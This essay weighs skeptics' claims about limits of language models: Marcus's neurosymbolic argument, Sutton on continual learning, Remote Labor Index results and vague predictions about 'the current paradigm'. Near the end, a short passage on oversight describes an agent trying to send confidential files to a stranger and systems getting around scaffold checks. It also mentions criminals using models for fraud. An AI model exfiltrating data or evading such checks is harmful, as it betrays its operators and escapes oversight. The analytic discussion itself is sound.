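The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus bases his argument on code in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025). He starts from the premise that neural networks learn well but generalize poorly, while symbolic systems such as programs, logic and databases do the reverse. He adds that leading models do much better when they can call a Python interpreter. When researchers at Apple had models attempt the Towers of Hanoi without code, the models failed with eight disks. Another group got much better results by letting them write programs. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, Grok 4 gained less and less from additional computing power, while tools raised its score considerably.

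A neural network that calls an interpreter is partly a symbolic system. Marcus therefore concludes that the industry has vindicated neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with symbolic systems, and that larger networks alone will not be enough. He considers this combination necessary for AGI but not sufficient. Belle and Marcus also reject the idea that scaling is all we need in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, where they argue that large models still have trouble with reliable symbolic reasoning.

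Marcus is right that code helps, and that some researchers were too quick to dismiss it. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2018 that recent progress had not come from "people putting programs inside". But a tool can be useful for a task the model could also do alone. Some models can now multiply nine-digit numbers without tools, and compiled networks can run whole programs inside their weights. The 2025 results show that the hybrid was better than the same model without tools at the time, but not that a neural network can't follow an algorithm reliably.

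In April 2026, after Claude Code's source code leaked, Marcus made a stronger claim about it. *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* describes a file of 3,167 lines with 486 branch points, which Marcus considers classic symbolic AI. He claims that Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic, not because of scaling. Counting branches can't establish this. We would have to change the scaffold and the model one at a time, keeping the other fixed. The Kaggle experiment by Brilliantov and colleagues and Anthropic's compaction test made comparisons like these, and both the model and the outside software mattered.

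Richard Sutton, who helped pioneer reinforcement learning, agrees with Marcus that language models are missing something essential, but not about the remedy. According to Scientific American, he considers it "probably a mistake" to add hand-designed symbolic parts. He wants agents that keep learning from their own experience, because the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator and no fixed approximation will stay accurate. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* reports his estimate that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence. He also calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable", so he would not expect this gap to last.

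Whether Marcus or Sutton is right about the design makes little difference to the question of danger. Marcus recommends a hybrid that companies already sell, and Sutton hopes to build an agent that improves by itself.

### If the missing part is close, or already available

Some people accept that models can't learn on the job but expect this to change soon. Current models hold a vast amount of information in their weights and context windows, but they have no way to move information from the window into the weights. If researchers find a reliable way to do this, models will gain the ability on top of everything else they can do, and progress could be sudden. People who make this argument call the situation a continual learning overhang.

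They point in particular to designs from Google. Titans, which Transformer describes, runs a small memory network beside a frozen main model and updates the small network's weights whenever something surprising happens. In another test from the *Nested Learning* project, a model had to learn two languages it barely knew, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. A standard model lost much of the first language when it started on the second, but a version with three memory levels did nearly as well as if it had learned only one.

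These results weaken Patel's premise that there is no obvious way to add learning to language models, but they don't show that a solution is close. The Hope models that Google trained from scratch had at most 1.3 billion weights, compared with an estimated trillion for Gemini 3 Pro. People also still have to choose what such systems learn. Training material may be part of the problem, because books and web pages rarely record someone failing at a task for weeks and gradually getting better.

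People who work on these models have also been too optimistic. Transformer quotes Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas as predicting that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. In late November, Patel still listed continual learning among the abilities models lack.

Another reply is that the gap may not matter much for safety even if it remains open, because harm comes from the whole system. In a fraud campaign that sends personal messages to a million people, the bare model can't remember who has replied, add up the stolen money or write to thousands of victims at once. A database, a few lines of code and many copies of the model can do all of this, and a criminal can set them up as easily as any business can.

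This reply is strong for memory, arithmetic and parallel copies, because the outside versions are cheap and widely available, but weaker for functions that nobody can attach yet. If an attack required a system to spend two years developing expertise in a field with no textbooks, and no combination of notes and training could achieve this, the gap would prevent that attack, but not the harms that current abilities are enough to cause. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger quoted in Transformer, makes a similar point about the economy. He thinks models stuck near their current level, without continual learning, could still have a transformational impact.

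Access to the weights also affects how easy it is to attach a part. Anyone can give a commercial model a notes file, but only its developer can change its weights or offer customers a way to train it. If a model's weights are public, anyone with suitable hardware can train an adapter.

### Frozen weights and paid freelance work

The Remote Labor Index provides the best evidence that fixed weights don't prevent rapid progress at real work. This test gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025 in *Remote Labor Index*, when the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, from November 2026, reports a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

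As far as is publicly known, none of these agents changed its weights while it worked. The learning took place between releases, when developers trained new models. In the same announcement, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra score about 21%. Fable's lead over them can't come from learning after release either, because none of the three learns that way. Much of what agents lacked in 2025 was evidently ordinary skill, as Greenblatt had suspected.

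Fable still fails on 58.7% of the projects, but this is weak evidence about its ability to learn on the job. A freelancer usually starts a single project without knowing the client, so the agent isn't at a disadvantage for having no history with them. It may have failed because it misread an image, worked carelessly or left out a file. The freelancer brings skills from years of practice, and the agent may fail some projects because it lacks them. But training before release can also supply such skills, and the rise in the success rate from 2.5% suggests that it often does.

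Patel wants an editor who understands his channel after six months, so an agent that succeeded on every project would not prove him wrong about learning. Testing his claim would require a series of projects for one client. Suppose an agent does 20 projects, with the client's comments after each, and we compare its last five results with those of an identical agent that starts each project with no notes or other memory. If people improve greatly over the same series and the agent doesn't, Patel's premise is correct for that kind of work. If the agent improves as much as people do, whether through notes or new weights, his premise is wrong.

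### Evidence for each conclusion

| Conclusion | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The bare model is limited | A proof for a given size and number of steps, or training that keeps failing at one size while larger models succeed | After suitable training, the same model does as well without the scaffold |
| The assembled system is limited | Failure at long, realistic work with the best available tools, notes and weight updates | Steady improvement over months in one job |
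| Outside parts give people places to inspect and intervene | Blocking the part stops the harm, and people do check it | The system gets around the part, or its user can switch off the checks |

The route-finding theorem supports the conclusion about the bare model, but only for a single pass or a very short chain of thought. Byrnes offers an argument and a proposed experiment for the same conclusion. Patel's 2025 essays concern the assembled system, since he tried notes, long instructions and compaction before giving up on them.

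Skeptics discuss inspection less often, although it is the only one of the three conclusions that directly concerns control. Inspecting an outside part can stop a harmful act only if the act depends on that part. An agent that tries to send a company's confidential files to a stranger needs a network connection, so a scaffold that checks every outgoing request can stop it. If it doesn't need its notes file, someone who reads the notes every day will notice nothing. Even a useful checkpoint protects people only from systems whose operators want the check, since a criminal who runs a public model on a private computer also controls the scaffold.

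### Could a prediction about "the current paradigm" fail?

Skeptics often predict that AI won't reach some level "within the current paradigm". Whether such a prediction can be proved wrong depends on what counts as leaving the paradigm, and people use the word very differently. Marcus declared that the paradigm had changed because Claude Code combines a model with ordinary code. By that standard it changed in 2023, when, by his own account, OpenAI first connected a model to Python. Transformer calls Titans and *Nested Learning* new paradigms because they alter the network's design. In June 2026, Patel also described a bet that would need no weight updates, in which context windows get long enough that six months of work experience might fit into one.

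Adding a notes file doesn't change how a model works or how developers train it, so it would be odd to call that a new paradigm. Weight updates are a harder case. If the paradigm means transformers that learn from large amounts of data through small adjustments to their weights, then a system that keeps making these adjustments after release still belongs to it. Cursor already does this, retraining all of its model's weights every few hours. If the paradigm means that weights stay frozen after release, Cursor has arguably left it, although most of its users probably didn't notice.

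Suppose a skeptic predicts that the current paradigm will never produce a good video editor, and in 2029 a language model that trains a small adapter every night does the job well. The skeptic can say that nightly training is a new paradigm and that the prediction was correct. Almost any successful system will differ from today's in some way, so if the skeptic never defines "the current paradigm", no result can prove the prediction wrong. A much more informative prediction would be that no system built around a transformer will do the job by 2029, whatever tools, notes or weight updates people add.

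Patel's bet on taxes is a good example to follow because he specified a task, a standard and a year, and didn't mention paradigms. Since he gave it even odds, one result can't show whether he was right, but a series of such bets would show how good his judgment is. His bet on learning any white-collar job is vaguer, because people could argue for years about whether a system learns as easily as a person.

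Patel also defends some moving of the goalposts. If someone had shown him Gemini 3 in 2020, he writes, he would have been certain that it could automate half of all knowledge work. When it didn't, he concluded that jobs require more than he had realized. He expected something similar by 2030, with much better continual learning and hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue, but still no AGI. Revising a theory of what work requires is reasonable, provided that the forecaster counts the earlier prediction as wrong.
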